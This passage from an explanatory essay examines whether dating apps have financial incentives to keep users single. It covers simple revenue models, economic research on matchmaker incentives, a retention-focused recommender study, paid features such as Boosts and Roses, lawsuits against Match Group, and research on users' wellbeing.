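In the simulation based on South Korean data, the recommender that earned the most money produced fewer matches than the one designed to produce matches. Critics of dating apps argue more broadly that a company has a reason to keep people single because it loses a customer whenever a match turns into a relationship. In *Match Group Doesn't Want You to Find Love*, Leiken (2026) writes that "a user who finds their person is a user who leaves", and that the apps' algorithms optimise for engagement instead.

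The charge is that, other things being equal, a company earns more from users who stay single, and that companies therefore show people worse matches than they could. A forum commenter called ofer argued that companies probably use machine learning to choose profiles, and have an incentive to train it to avoid matches that make both people leave the app for good. If such matches are predictable, software trained to keep users active could learn to avoid them without anyone deciding that it should.

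The companies acknowledge one part of the claim about money, which is that successful users leave. Bumble's *Annual Report 2025* lists members "finding meaningful relationships on our platforms" among more than twenty things that could reduce its membership or engagement. Listed companies have to disclose such risks, so the disclosure isn't evidence that Bumble tries to keep members single.

### The value of one subscriber

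A simple model shows when success costs a company money. Suppose Maya pays *p* a month. Each month she has a chance *h* of leaving because she is in a relationship, and a chance *u* of leaving because she is frustrated. If these add up to 1 in 5, she stays for five months on average. In general she stays for 1/(*h* + *u*) months, so the company can expect to earn

*p* / (*h* + *u*).

The table shows what happens at $20 a month when better matching doubles her chance of success.

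| | *h* | *u* | Average stay | Expected revenue | Chance of leaving with a partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.05 | 0.15 | 5 months | $100 | 25% |
| Success doubles | 0.10 | 0.15 | 4 months | $80 | 40% |
| Success doubles and frustration falls | 0.10 | 0.08 | 5.6 months | $111 | 56% |

A recommender that finds Maya a partner sooner will probably also give her better conversations along the way, and people having good conversations are less likely to give up. The critics' $80 case leaves out this effect. Revenue depends only on the sum of *h* and *u*, so better matching raises revenue if it reduces frustrated departures by more than it increases happy ones. In this example, that happens if *u* falls below 0.10.

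The price is realistic, since Match Group earned about $20 a month from each paying user in the last quarter of 2025, but the two chances are invented. A white paper by weAttract estimated that about one in ten people who cancelled Match.com in 2003 said they had found a relationship there, which is an old and rough guide to the relative size of the two chances. If Maya's total chance of leaving is still 0.20, that ratio makes her chance of leaving for a relationship (*h*) 0.02 and her chance of leaving out of frustration (*u*) 0.18. Doubling *h* then costs the company only $9, which it can recover by cutting *u* by a ninth, compared with a third at the starting point in the table. So an app that pairs off fewer people gains less from preventing those successes and more from reducing its other customers' frustration.

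The model assumes that the price and both chances stay constant, that Maya pays from the day she joins, and that attracting and serving her costs nothing. It doesn't account for Tom, who may also be a subscriber, leaving with her, or for everyone else having two fewer people to meet. It also leaves out users who never pay, although subscribers need them in the pool.

The weakest assumption is that a company can adjust *h* separately from *u*. To keep Maya and Tom apart because they would be happy together, it would have to predict their happiness, and the speed-dating researchers could not predict even initial attraction between a particular pair. Unlike those researchers, a company does know which matched pairs both went quiet a few weeks after they started talking. It could also lower *h* by making everyone's recommendations worse, but that would raise *u*.

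In *Positive Customer Churn*, Dechant, Spann and Becker (2019) combined usage records with survey answers from 1,369 customers of an online dating service to separate people who left satisfied from people who left dissatisfied. They point out that clinics and weight-loss services also lose customers by succeeding. According to a summary on the blog Rimtailing (2020), customers who sent many more messages than they received were less likely to leave because the service had worked for them and more likely to leave because it had not. Receiving many more messages than they sent made no difference to either likelihood.

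This suggests that *h* and *u* often move in opposite directions, as in the $111 case. A recommender that steered Maya towards people likely to answer her might both help her find someone and stop her from giving up. However, the researchers only observed these customers and didn't experiment on them. People may write more messages because they get few replies, so the imbalance could result from poor prospects that no recommender would change.

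### Word of mouth and returning customers

Successful users can also bring in new ones. Suppose that each person who leaves in a relationship brings in *r* new subscribers, who behave just as Maya did. Let *R* be everything the company eventually earns because Maya joined. She leaves with a partner with probability *h*/(*h* + *u*), and each subscriber she then brings in is also worth *R*, so

*R* = *p*/(*h* + *u*) + *r* × *h*/(*h* + *u*) × *R*.

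Solving for *R* gives

*R* = *p* / (*h* + *u* − *hr*).

If *r* is 1, the two terms with *h* cancel and leave *p*/*u*, which is $133 in the example. The company earns the same however many people find partners, because each user who leaves with a partner brings in one new user. If *r* is above 1, the company earns more when more people find partners. If *r* is 0.5, doubling *h* still reduces revenue, from $114 to $100, but by less than it does without referrals.

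Match Group's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2025, states that the success of existing users attracts new ones by word of mouth. All its brands rely on such recommendations to some degree, as well as on advertising. Someone replying to ofer likewise argued that, since most people leave a dating app eventually, the company is far better off if they leave as a couple. Another commenter doubted that an app as famous as Tinder still needs the publicity. That doubt is consistent with the Korean popularity study. According to Carnegie Mellon University, the study concluded that a young platform needs a high match rate to build its reputation but may shift its focus to revenue as it matures.

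How much word of mouth protects users therefore depends on *r*, for which outsiders have no good estimate. A value of 1 would be hard to reach, because Maya and Tom would together have to bring in two paying customers who would not have joined anyway.

Some relationships end, and a customer who comes back after a break-up is worth as much to the company as a new one, so *r* can include both. If 40% of successful users eventually return, and successful users bring in an average of 0.3 new subscribers each, *r* is 0.7, and doubling *h* costs the company 8% of its revenue instead of 20%.

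But returning customers also make short relationships more profitable than lasting ones. In *Search, Matching, and Online Platforms*, Antler, Bird and Fershtman (2024) model how this affects a platform with no competitors. The modeled platform can tell which people suit Maya at least moderately well, and she meets one of them at random. The couple leave the platform and gradually learn how well they suit each other. If either is disappointed, they separate and can pay to search again.

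In this model, the platform can improve its technology by introducing people faster or by predicting compatibility better. Faster introductions don't make couples better suited, but they make starting again more attractive, so more couples separate and profits rise. If the platform predicts compatibility better, more couples stay together and profits fall. It therefore has a reason to make dates easier to find but not to make relationships last. Users would gain from both improvements, and under fairly mild assumptions the platform would also lower its fee.

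Antler and colleagues assume that new users join for free, so all of the platform's income comes from people whose earlier relationships failed. They compare this to the free trials that many platforms offer. The assumption probably makes this conflict look worse than it is, because real apps also earn money from people who are still looking for their first partner there, and those people will pay more for a service that works.

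*Price of Anarchy in Algorithmic Matching of Romantic Partners* (Abeliuk, Elbassioni and colleagues, 2024) assumes that people rarely return after a hopeless match or a perfect one. In one version of its model, a user whose match has quality *q*, on a scale from 0 to 1, returns with probability *q*(1 − *q*). A user would return 9% of the time after a match of quality 0.9 and 25% of the time after a match of quality 0.5, so a platform that wants users to return would prefer the mediocre match.

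Abeliuk and colleagues proved that the harm to users has a limit that does not depend on how many people use the platform. They take this as a sign that large sites can grow without becoming less efficient. But with the return chances above, their formula guarantees users only about 18% of the benefit of the best possible matching. The true loss may be much smaller than the roughly 82% this allows.

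### Competition

In *Matchmaker competition and technology provision*, Wu, Zhang and Padmanabhan (2018) used game theory to study when matchmakers would offer less effective technology than they could. In their model, a monopolist has a reason to match people slowly when customers value the service highly, because it can charge them a lot and so loses a lot each time one leaves. Competition weakens this incentive because it lowers prices, which makes each departure less costly, and because a firm with poor technology risks losing customers to a better one.

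Wu and colleagues found two forces that work against good matching. First, each person who leaves makes the service less useful to those who remain, so a matchmaker may hold on to its users partly for the sake of the others. Second, patient customers weaken the incentive to match people well, even when matchmakers compete. Wu and Padmanabhan explain in INSEAD Knowledge's *Do Dating Apps Really Want You to Find Love?* that people in a hurry to settle down will pay extra for technology that works, while those who are happy to wait will stay with a cheaper, less effective service and switch when they feel ready.

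Abeliuk and colleagues also ran an experiment with human subjects in an artificial matching market. Competition between matching sites aligned the designers' interests with the users' and improved the matches. This supports the theory, though the subjects were not choosing their own partners in a real dating market.

Real dating apps face competition. Bumble warns its investors that customers can switch easily and often use several apps at once. But Maya can compare apps only by what she sees on them. She will soon notice if one gives her more matches than another, but she might need years, and the experiences of many friends, to learn which produces more lasting relationships. Competition is therefore likely to improve matches and conversations more than later outcomes.

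Concentrated ownership weakens the pressure further. Leiken puts Match Group's share of the market at roughly two-thirds. Match Group disputes that any one brand is dominant and says that its own apps compete with one another. It also tells investors that its broad range of brands is an advantage because many customers use several services, at once or in turn.

In the revenue model, suppose 40% of the people who leave one app in frustration move to another that the same company owns, and pay as much there. The company loses only the other 60%, so it expects to earn 20/(0.05 + 0.09) = $143 from Maya. Doubling *h* reduces this to $105, a fall of 26%, compared with 20% when nobody switches to a sister app. The fall is larger because the company keeps some of the revenue from frustrated users but none from happy couples, who leave all its apps.

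### Different ways to charge

Monthly fees cause much of the conflict. If Maya paid a single fee on joining, the company would earn the same whether she found someone in a week or a year. *Pricing Strategies for Online Dating Platforms*, which models a monopoly, compares subscriptions with contracts of this kind and describes the contracts as only "ostensibly" aligning the two sides' interests. One reason for doubt is that, in the simple model, neither *h* nor *u* affects what the company earns from Maya under a single fee. The company therefore has no reason to keep her single, but also no reason, apart from its reputation, to help her.

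A commission on success would do more. If Maya paid $400 only on entering a relationship, the company would expect $100 from her at the table's starting point and $160 after her chance of success doubled. Wu and Padmanabhan recommend commissions where they are practical, and otherwise a large fee in advance, which some expensive matchmakers already charge. Apps would struggle to collect a commission because they seldom learn which couples form, and couples would have a reason not to tell them. Match Group sells subscriptions lasting from one week to six months. The longer ones work a little like a contract, since a customer who finds a partner in the first month of a six-month subscription has already paid for the other five.

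In *(Mis-)Matchmaker*, Gieselmann (2025) asks what a monopoly platform would do with good data on its users if it could not charge them much. In her model, everyone agrees on how desirable each person is, and the value of a relationship to each partner is the product of the two people's desirability. The platform shows each user one person per round and charges for every round.

An example with invented numbers shows how an app could profit from bad recommendations. Suppose popular users have a desirability of 2 and everyone else has 1, and each partner's gain from a relationship is $10 times the product of the couple's desirabilities. Two popular people then gain $40 each, two less popular people gain $10 each, and a mixed couple gain $20 each. Nobody will pay more than $5 a round. If the app immediately introduces everyone to an equally desirable person, they all accept and the app earns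 $5 from each.

Now suppose half of the platform's recommendations are mixed. Tom, who is popular, sees Nina, who is not. He turns her down because he would meet another popular person within two more rounds on average. That would leave him with $40 − $10 = $30, instead of the $20 he would get with Nina. Nina would have accepted him, but she has to pay for another round too. Everyone now takes two rounds on average, so the platform earns $10 from each person. The same kinds of couples form as before, only later, and Nina has paid as much as her eventual relationship is worth to her.

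To do this, the platform has to know who will reject whom, so Gieselmann concludes that more data can lead to worse matching. In some cases the platform also creates mismatched couples. If it could charge popular users $40 and the others $10 in advance, it would earn more by matching everyone at once. Gieselmann gives several reasons why real platforms might not do so. They may face limits on what they can charge, people who dislike paying may put up with advertisements instead, and people who overestimate their appeal expect a short search and end up paying for a long one.

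The model leaves out rivals and reputation, and it assumes that users agree more about who is desirable than they really do. It still shows that slow matching can be profitable even when the platform knows exactly how to match people quickly.

### A recommender designed for retention

In *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness*, Kishimoto, Takehi and colleagues (2026) present a recommender whose stated goal is to keep users on the platform. They argue that most platforms ultimately want to retain users because subscription income depends on it, and that neither maximising matches nor distributing exposure fairly reliably achieves this. Two of the seven researchers work for CyberAgent, a Japanese internet company. The team is trying to help people who leave because they get too few matches, not to stop couples from forming.

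The study starts with the records of a large Japanese dating app. Among people who logged in during February 2025, those with few matches that month were much less likely to log in again in March. The first few matches made the most difference. After that, the retention curve, which plots the share of users who return against their number of matches, flattened.

A flattening curve means that a match raises retention more when it goes to someone who has few. Suppose 50% of users with no matches stay, 70% of those with one and 80% of those with two. Among users with ten matches, 90% stay, and an eleventh match adds only half a percentage point. Maya has one match, Tom has ten and Omar has none. Maya's chance of a match is 0.6 with Tom and 0.3 with Omar.

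| Profile shown to Maya | Gain in Maya's chance of staying | Gain in his chance of staying | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | 0.6 × 10 = 6 points | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 points | 6.3 points |
| Omar | 0.3 × 10 = 3 points | 0.3 × 20 = 6 points | 9 points |

A recommender that maximised matches would show her Tom. The new one, called Matching for Retention or MRet, shows her Omar.

Choosing a whole list is harder, because the value of each profile to Maya depends on the others she sees, and comparing every possible list would take far too long. MRet instead gives each profile its own score and sorts by it. Let *f*(user, *m*) be the chance that a user with *m* matches stays, and let *r* now stand for the chance that Maya and Omar match. If Maya already has *m* matches and Omar has *n*, his score on her list is

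*f*(Maya, *m* + *Ar*)/*A* + *f*(Omar, *n* + *r*) − *f*(Omar, *n*).

Here *A* is the total attention Maya gives the list, counting the top profile as 1. If she gives the second of five profiles half as much attention as the first, the third profile one-third as much, and so on, *A* is about 2.3. The quantity *Ar* is the number of matches she would expect if every profile on the list suited her as well as Omar's. As long as retention curves flatten, sorting by this score maximises a guaranteed minimum for the list's true benefit. In a tiny market of 20 people on each side, the researchers could also compute the best possible lists, and MRet's lists did almost exactly as well as those.

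Kishimoto and colleagues first tested MRet on 2,000 simulated users, half on each side of the market. MRet kept more users than any rival method, although it produced only about 70% as many matches as a recommender designed to maximise them. The match-maximising recommender kept barely more users than random lists because so many of its extra matches went to people who already had plenty. A fairness method that gave people exposure in proportion to their appeal also kept fewer users than MRet because it didn't account for how many matches each person needed.

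The researchers built the simulated users so that matches beyond a personal threshold made almost no difference to whether they stayed. The simulation therefore shows that MRet can exploit such a pattern where it exists. A test on data from the Japanese app is better evidence about real people. It used past matches among 1,000 men and 1,000 women who had been fairly active, and collaborative filtering to estimate the chances of a match between pairs who had never met on the app. The retention curves came from 60,000 other records, which the researchers sorted into five groups of men and five of women.

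Matches were rare in these data, and the random and fair recommenders lost many more users than the one that maximised matches. MRet kept the most users, but its advantage depended on having enough records to learn the curves from. With 2,000 records instead of the usual 5,000, it was only certain to do as well as the match-maximising recommender. This test was also a simulation, and no real user has received MRet's recommendations.

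The curves may also exaggerate how much matches bring users back. Someone who opens the app every day in February will collect more matches than someone who opens it twice, and will be more likely to open it in March even if the matches lead to nothing. If so, an app that gave Omar an extra match would gain less than his group's curve implies. Measuring how much less would require an experiment that gave extra matches to randomly chosen users.

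A more basic problem is that the researchers counted everyone who did not log in the following month as lost. A couple who met on the app and then deleted it would count as two losses.

MRet can't single out a promising couple to keep apart, because it considers how many matches people have had and not with whom. It could still penalise success. Suppose women over 35 often found a partner by their fifth match, so their retention curve fell after that point. The scoring rule would treat a sixth match as harmful and move these women down men's lists. Kishimoto and colleagues do not report that this happened, but the rule would allow it. A system that also used the details of each match to predict who would leave could keep promising couples apart, as Ofer described.

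MRet produced fewer matches, but its users would not necessarily be worse off. Many of the lost matches would have gone to people who had more than they could pursue, while people who would otherwise have had none got a few. MRet might well lead to more relationships than a recommender that maximised matches, but Kishimoto and colleagues did not measure relationships.

### Evidence that an app withholds good matches

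The economic models show that a company can have a reason to match people badly, and in the work on MRet, researchers openly treat retention as the goal. Neither is evidence that any dating app holds back good matches. Wu and Padmanabhan write that they are not accusing firms of deliberately providing substandard technology, since a firm that could not satisfy its customers would not survive long.

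The closest thing to direct evidence in this research comes from recruiting. A senior executive complained to Wu and Padmanabhan that his firm's technology worked so well that satisfied clients were leaving faster than the sales team could replace them. The firm decided to try less effective technology. The account is second-hand and the firm is unnamed, but it shows that at least one matching business recognised the incentive and acted on it.

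To prove the same of a dating app, someone would need its internal records. These might show that the company ranked pairs lower because they were likely to leave together, or that managers kept a change they knew led to fewer couples. A company that tracks only retention might have no such records, because it would not know how its changes affected the number of couples. If a new ranking lowers Maya's monthly chance of leaving from 0.20 to 0.18, her expected value to the company rises from $100 to $111. The company earns the extra $11 whether the ranking made her less likely to give up or less likely to meet someone, and it can't tell which unless it asks people why they leave.

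## Are paid features and app designs built to hold people?

A minority of users pay for dating apps, mainly to get a better place in other people's queues or to see information that the app has but doesn't show to free users.

### What the apps sell

Tinder's Boost makes a user one of the top profiles in their area for 30 minutes. Tinder's *What is Boost?* promises up to ten times as many profile views. A Super Boost raises that to up to 100 times, according to Tinder's *Used Boost or Super Boost and didn't get any new matches*, which also warns that neither product guarantees a match. Tinder Platinum subscribers get Priority Likes, which reach people before non-subscribers' likes, according to Tinder's *What are Priority Likes?*.

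Hinge sells similar advantages through HingeX, its most expensive tier, which cost nearly $300 a year in early 2024. Hinge's *Subscriber Experience* describes a weaker boost that lasts for the whole subscription. A subscriber's likes also stay near the top of other people's lists for seven days, though below any Roses.

HingeX also changes subscribers' main feed, Discover, to give priority to people who are "more your type", based on whom the subscriber has recently liked or skipped. Hinge is selling a better version of its recommender. Justin McLeod, its founder, told Ventresca that the company charges only for what it can't give away. That is a reasonable defence of charging for Roses, which would lose their value if everyone had an unlimited supply, but a weak one for better recommendations, because Hinge can tailor Maya's feed to her taste without making Nina's worse, unless they both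 want the same few men. Free users' feeds also reflect their past likes, so the difference is one of degree, and Hinge does not say how large it is.

Both apps also put some profiles in a separate pool. Tinder gives everyone one free Top Pick a day and gives Gold and Platinum subscribers a daily set, which disappears after 24 hours. Hinge's equivalent is Standouts, its Roses-only feed of sought-after people. Hinge says a profile there may appear in the ordinary feed on a later day but doesn't guarantee it, so the "Rose Jail" complaint is partly right. Hinge also says that people who get so much attention may no longer be looking for a match, so Maya could spend a Rose (about $10 for three) on someone who has stopped looking.

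### Why bought exposure is partly zero-sum

The number of people viewing profiles stays the same when someone uses a Boost. Suppose 1,000 men use an app in Maya's city, and the women there view men's profiles 5,000 times in an evening, an average of five views per man. A Boost makes the app ten times as likely to show a man's profile.

| Men who buy a Boost | Views for each buyer | Views for each other man |
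|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.6 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 26.3 | 2.6 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | – |

If only one man buys a Boost, his extra views come from the 999 other men, who each lose too few to notice. When half the men buy, each buyer gets less than twice the views he used to get for free, and the others lose more than 80% of theirs. When everyone buys, each man is back to five views, and the company has sold 1,000 Boosts. Yet whatever the others do, each man gets ten times as many views by buying as by not buying. Heavy use of Boosts can therefore create more demand for them.

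The women are worse off too, because the app shows them men who have paid ahead of men who might suit them better. Hinge says its always-on boost does not override other people's preferences, but that only means the boosted men still pass each woman's filters.

Paid exposure could help someone like Omar, whose early bad luck led the app to stop showing his profile. A few randomly assigned views would help him in the same way for free.

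Roses also signal strong interest, and a signal works only if it is scarce. Yoo and colleagues point out that economists use the same idea in their own job market, where the American Economic Association lets each applicant signal special interest to at most two employers. Nobody can buy a third signal, so employers know the applicant chose them over others. Hinge's free weekly Rose works similarly, but a purchased Rose may show only that Tom has money to spare. McLeod said Roses are twice as effective as likes at getting someone a date. Some of that advantage may come from their place at the top of the list, and some from senders saving them for people they have a real chance with.

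### Seeing who likes you

Many apps charge users to see who has liked them. Without this feature, Maya has to like Tom to find out whether he likes her. In *So, Who Likes You?* (2023), Ravi Bapna, Edward McFowland and colleagues measured the value of this information. In their 2016 experiment, which also produced Yoo and colleagues' findings on sorting, a large North American platform chose 100,000 new users and gave a random half of them the feature free for 30 days.

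Women with the feature sent 7.4% more messages and got 14.4% more matches, while men with it got 11.5% more matches. Jui Ramaprasad, one of the researchers, told Maryland Smith Research (2022) that a like from someone more attractive can encourage people to look at more profiles, while a like from someone they find unattractive can discourage them. The encouragement disappeared when the gap in desirability was greatest, such as when a highly desirable man liked a woman of low desirability.

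The benefit did not clearly outlast the feature. The appendix to *So, Who Likes You?*, which analyses 11,171 women and 28,549 men, reports no significant difference in matches received during the following month. It also reports that the feature was rare among the people these users had looked at: about 1% of those the women had looked at had it, and about 0.5% of those the men had looked at. The experiment therefore measures the advantage of being among the few who have the feature. Some of the extra matches may have come at other people's expense, for example if someone was busy talking to a user with the feature and ignored another user.

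Yoo and colleagues estimated the wider effect with a simulation. They ranked each person's possible partners by that person's estimated preferences. Under the version of the Gale–Shapley procedure that favours women, the feature moved the average partner up that ranking by about one percentage point for men and two for women. These results suggest that the feature mainly helps people get matches more easily, rather than get much better ones.

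Charging users to see who liked them is the best-documented case of an app withholding something that would help its free users. The company already has this information and could show it to everyone at almost no cost. But it withholds the information openly, and a company that lets most people use its app for free has to charge for something.

### Unpredictable rewards

Critics often compare swiping to playing a slot machine. Suppose each of Maya's likes has a 1 in 20 chance of producing a match. She gets one match per 20 likes on average, but even after 40 likes without a match, the chance on her next like is still 1 in 20, so she never reaches an obvious place to stop. If the app instead gave her a match on every twentieth like, she could stop after each match, knowing that the next 19 likes would bring nothing. In the psychologist B. F. Skinner's experiments, animals that got food after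 an unpredictable number of responses kept responding at a high, steady rate.

Balki, in *Are Dating App Algorithms Making Men Lonely* (2025), argues that dating apps resemble casinos, which must pay out enough to keep people playing but not so much that they leave satisfied. The comparison describes the experience of swiping better than it explains the cause, because a casino sets its own odds, while much of the uncertainty on a dating app comes from other people. People who placed personal ads in newspapers also did not know when a reply would come.

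Companies do control how people encounter that uncertainty. An app can interrupt Maya's swiping to announce a match, or tell her about all her matches once a day. It can show an endless supply of profiles or stop after ten. It can also set deadlines. Tinder urges users not to delay because Top Picks vanish after 24 hours, and Hinge's Standouts page displays the time left before new profiles replace the current ones. Daily deadlines give people a reason to open the app every day, even if they hadn't planned to look for a date.

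None of this shows that the designs cause compulsive use. Someone who happily swipes for two hours a day is a heavy user, but compulsive users have trouble stopping when they try. Psychologists published a Problematic Tinder Use Scale in 2016 to measure the problem. Such questionnaires can identify people who say they have lost control, but not which feature, if any, is responsible. Lonely or anxious people may be more likely to use any app compulsively. Balki himself calls for research that separates the effects of particular features from the effects of using the apps at all.

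A dating company could quite easily test whether immediate match announcements hold people. It could announce matches immediately to half its users and once a day to the other half, then compare how long they swiped, how many wanted to cut down and couldn't, and how many went on dates. If the daily group swiped less but just as many of them went on dates, the immediate announcements would be keeping people swiping without helping them get dates. No dating company appears to have published a test like this.

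### Do apps throttle matches to sell upgrades?

Throttling means showing a user to fewer people, or keeping likely matches away from them, so that they will pay for what they are missing. Unlike selling Boosts, which raises the exposure of people who pay, throttling would be secret and would lower a user's ordinary exposure.

Balki writes that there is "both algorithmic and natural throttling" of matches, which frustrates men in particular. He wants governments to ban throttling and features that let people pay for an advantage. He adds to the usual argument that companies lose subscribers when matches succeed, saying that men are the largest group of paying users and that companies now use AI to maximize revenue.

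Balki's article is a viewpoint piece that relies on other publications and contains no data on how any app ranks people. When he discusses the motive for keeping customers, he calls the idea a conjecture. He also claims that successful dates bring a company no revenue, which overlooks word of mouth and returning customers. He notes that very few studies have looked at throttling, and he predicts that frustrated men will eventually leave and cancel their subscriptions, which gives companies a reason not to throttle.

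His proposed ban on paying for an advantage has a better basis than his claim about throttling. The case for a ban doesn't depend on proving a secret practice, because the companies advertise what they sell and the arithmetic of Boosts shows who loses. The drawback is that apps would have to replace the lost revenue, perhaps through advertising or fees for users who now pay nothing.

Many users share Balki's suspicion. *When the "Matchmaker" Does Not Have Your Interest at Heart* (2024) analysed 7,043 reviews of Tinder and interviews with 30 of its users. It describes a "conflict of interest" theory that Tinder promises to find people a partner but makes money by keeping them on the app. Users who held this theory suspected Tinder of hiding their profiles, manipulating their matches, and showing them many people who would never match with them. They blamed the algorithm for hurting their self-esteem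 and sabotaging possible relationships.

The study is good evidence of what these users believe, but it cannot show whether they are right, because neither reviewers nor interviewees could see how Tinder ranked them. People angry enough to write a review are also unlikely to be typical users. The beliefs matter even if they are false, because users act on them. Some interviewees deliberately behaved in counter-intuitive ways to disrupt the algorithm, and Ventresca found TikTok videos advising Hinge users to decline matches and likes strategically. If Maya passes on men she likes to game the algorithm, the recommender misjudges her taste and her suggestions get worse, which makes her surer that the app is working against her.

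Ordinary ranking can also produce the drop in likes that makes people suspicious. Suppose an app shows Omar, a new user, to 100 women on his first day to find out who likes him, and to ten a day after that. If 5% of them like him, he gets five likes on the first day and then about one every two days. If the app then offers him a Boost, the drop could just as easily be a sensible way to handle the cold start problem, where an app has little data on new users, as a tactic to make him pay.

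To tell these apart, an auditor would need the company's records of how it ranked people before they paid for anything. Suppose two groups of men are equally active, live in the same places and have the same predicted chance of a match, but the company expects only one group to buy a Boost when short of likes. If the likely buyers get 40 views a day and the others get 60, something other than suitability is lowering the likely buyers' exposure. The company's instructions to its engineers, or the goal it trained the software to maximise, could then show whether it intended to do so.

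Outsiders could run a weaker test by recruiting several hundred new users, buying one-month subscriptions for a random half, and letting them lapse. If the former subscribers then received fewer likes than users who never had a subscription, the company might be penalizing them for leaving. But the difference could also have an innocent cause, such as most people nearby having already seen the subscribers' profiles, so the result would justify demanding the records but couldn't replace them.

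### What courts and regulators have established

A lawsuit might have made such records public. In February 2024, several users filed a proposed class action against Match Group, *Oksayan v. Match Group*, in federal court in San Francisco. They alleged that Tinder, Hinge and The League use addictive, game-like features to trap people in a "perpetual pay-to-play loop", as quoted in MLex's *Litigation alleging dating apps have addictive design*.

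The court never decided whether this was true. Later in 2024, the judge ruled that the claims belonged in arbitration, where a private decision-maker hears a dispute instead of a court. The case was over by December 2025, according to MLex's *Match Group addictive design litigation terminated in US following arbitration ruling* (2025). The ruling was about where the users could bring their claims, so it is not evidence for either side. It also meant that no public trial would examine how the apps work.

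The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Match Group in 2019 over practices at Match.com. Its most serious allegation involved the same curiosity that makes people pay to see who likes them. The FTC said Match.com sent people advertisements about members who were supposedly interested in them, although the company had often already flagged those members' profiles as possible frauds. People had to subscribe to read the members' messages. MediaPost's *Judge Throws Out Key FTC Claims Against Match.com* reports that, according to the FTC, the company's own analysis found that almost 500,000 people subscribed within 24 hours of receiving an advertisement for a fraudulent profile between June 2016 and May 2018.

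Match (2019) replied that the FTC had misrepresented internal emails and chosen its data selectively, and that the site blocked 96% of bots and fake accounts within a day. In March 2022, the judge dismissed two of the five counts, including the one about the advertisements. According to the court docket on PacerMonitor, the reason was Section 230, a US law that protects online services from liability for what their users post. The judge therefore did not decide whether the company had misled anyone.

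Match Group settled the rest of the case in August 2025 for $14 million. One of the remaining claims concerned a guarantee of six free months for subscribers who did not "meet someone special". The FTC said the company did not clearly explain that customers had to meet several onerous conditions first. An honest guarantee would give the company a small financial incentive to help subscribers meet someone, the opposite of the incentive critics complain about, but strict conditions remove most of that effect. The FTC also alleged that Match made subscriptions hard to cancel and locked people out of paid accounts after they disputed a charge and lost.

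The settlement requires Match Group to provide clear terms and simple cancellation, and bans it from retaliating against customers who dispute a bill. The company admitted no liability and told Fortune (2025) that the practices had ended years earlier or that the FTC had mischaracterised them. The law firm Roth Jackson reports that the court approved the order, but the FTC still listed the case as pending in August 2026.

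Making cancellation difficult holds customers more directly than anything in a recommender does. In the revenue model, it lowers the chance that Maya stops paying without changing her chance of finding a partner. Australia's consumer regulator brought a similar case against eHarmony in 2023 over what the company told customers about the price, length and automatic renewal of memberships, and won a judgment in 2026. That case also concerned the sale of subscriptions rather than the choice of matches.

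The largest payout came from a dispute over prices. From March 2015, Tinder charged Californians of about 30 and over more for its premium services. Levine (2026), in *Tinder $60.5M Age Discrimination Class Action Settlement*, gives the alleged prices of Tinder Plus as $19.99 a month for older users and $9.99 or $14.99 for younger ones. A lower court dismissed the case, but the California Court of Appeal revived it in 2018. It held that the pricing, as alleged, broke the state's civil rights law by relying on a generalisation about older people's incomes, when some people over 30 have less to spend than some under 30.

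Tinder denied wrongdoing and dropped age-based pricing everywhere in 2022, according to TechSpot's *Tinder settles age discrimination lawsuit for $60 million*. Mealey's (2026) reports that a judge gave final approval in June 2026 to a $60.5 million settlement, with more than $20.1 million going to lawyers. That leaves roughly $150 for each of about 268,000 customers, before other costs. No payment date had been set as of 19 August. The case shows that Tinder set prices by what it thought different groups would pay, which is common in business, but not whether it ranked those groups differently.

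A newer lawsuit concerns the recommender more directly. Law360's *Match.com Omits That Best Matches Cost Extra, Suit Says* describes a proposed class action in New York by a user who says Match.com attracts subscribers by advertising their "most compatible" matches without first disclosing that seeing them costs extra. The claim is unproven, and even if the suit succeeded, the company could comply by stating the charge more clearly.

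European law gives outsiders more ways to examine how dating apps work. Under the EU's data protection law, users can ask an app for the personal data it holds about them, but not for other people's data or a full explanation of how it ranks profiles. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to state the main factors their recommenders use and bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate people. It also lets approved researchers request internal data, but only from services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and no dating app appears to be that large.

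The European Commission has also been working on a Digital Fairness Act, intended to address addictive design and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. Such rules could restrict countdowns, endless feeds and obstructive cancellation pages, which an inspector can see by opening the app. Throttling would not be visible on the screen, so a ban on it would be hard to enforce unless regulators or researchers could also examine the ranking records of companies below the 45 million threshold.

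## Are dating apps bad for people's wellbeing?

We can't tell whether an app harms people from its company's motives alone. An app could make its users miserable without hiding anyone's matches, or overcharge them and still leave them happier than they would have been without it. Most studies compare dating app users with non-users. A few follow users over time, and one comes close to a natural experiment.

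### Users compared with non-users

On average, people who use dating apps report somewhat worse mental health than people who don't. Liesel Sharabi led a meta-analysis that pooled 17 years of research on about 26,000 people. It found more depression, anxiety and loneliness among users, according to English News in Levels' *Are You Stuck in the Dating App Burnout Cycle?*. The gap varied between studies, but differences by type of app, relationship status, sexual orientation and culture were not statistically significant.

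A second meta-analysis, *The Mental Health and Well-Being Outcomes of Swiping-Based Dating App Use*, pooled 27 studies of 21,263 people and found small to moderate associations between app use and distress (0.25 standard deviations), body image (0.32) and general wellbeing (0.09). If the distress figure is read as a gap between users and non-users, the average user is more distressed than about 60% of non-users, compared with 50% if there were no gap.

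The link with body image is also more consistent than the link with mental health and wellbeing. PsyPost's *Are dating apps affecting your body image?*, written by the researchers themselves, summarizes a review of 45 studies. Of the 22 studies on body image, 19 found a significant negative relationship with app use, compared with 14 of the 29 on mental health and wellbeing. This count is crude because a small study can easily miss a real effect, but the contrast makes sense for apps where people judge each other mainly by photographs.

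Almost all of the 45 studies were cross-sectional, meaning that they surveyed people only once. Such a study can't show whether the apps made people unhappy or unhappy people turned to the apps. Suppose the apps have no effect on loneliness, and 25 people in a group of 100 are lonely. If 40% of the lonely people and 20% of the others use an app, the users are 10 lonely people and 15 others. A survey would then find loneliness twice as common among users (10 out of 25, or 40%) as among non-users (15 out of 75, or 20%).

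Relationship status causes a similar problem. Most people with partners have no reason to use a dating app, so unless researchers compare only single people, they are partly measuring the difference between being single and being in a couple. Positive churn makes this worse, because a survey of current users leaves out people who met a partner on an app and then deleted it. The users who remain include many for whom the app hasn't worked.

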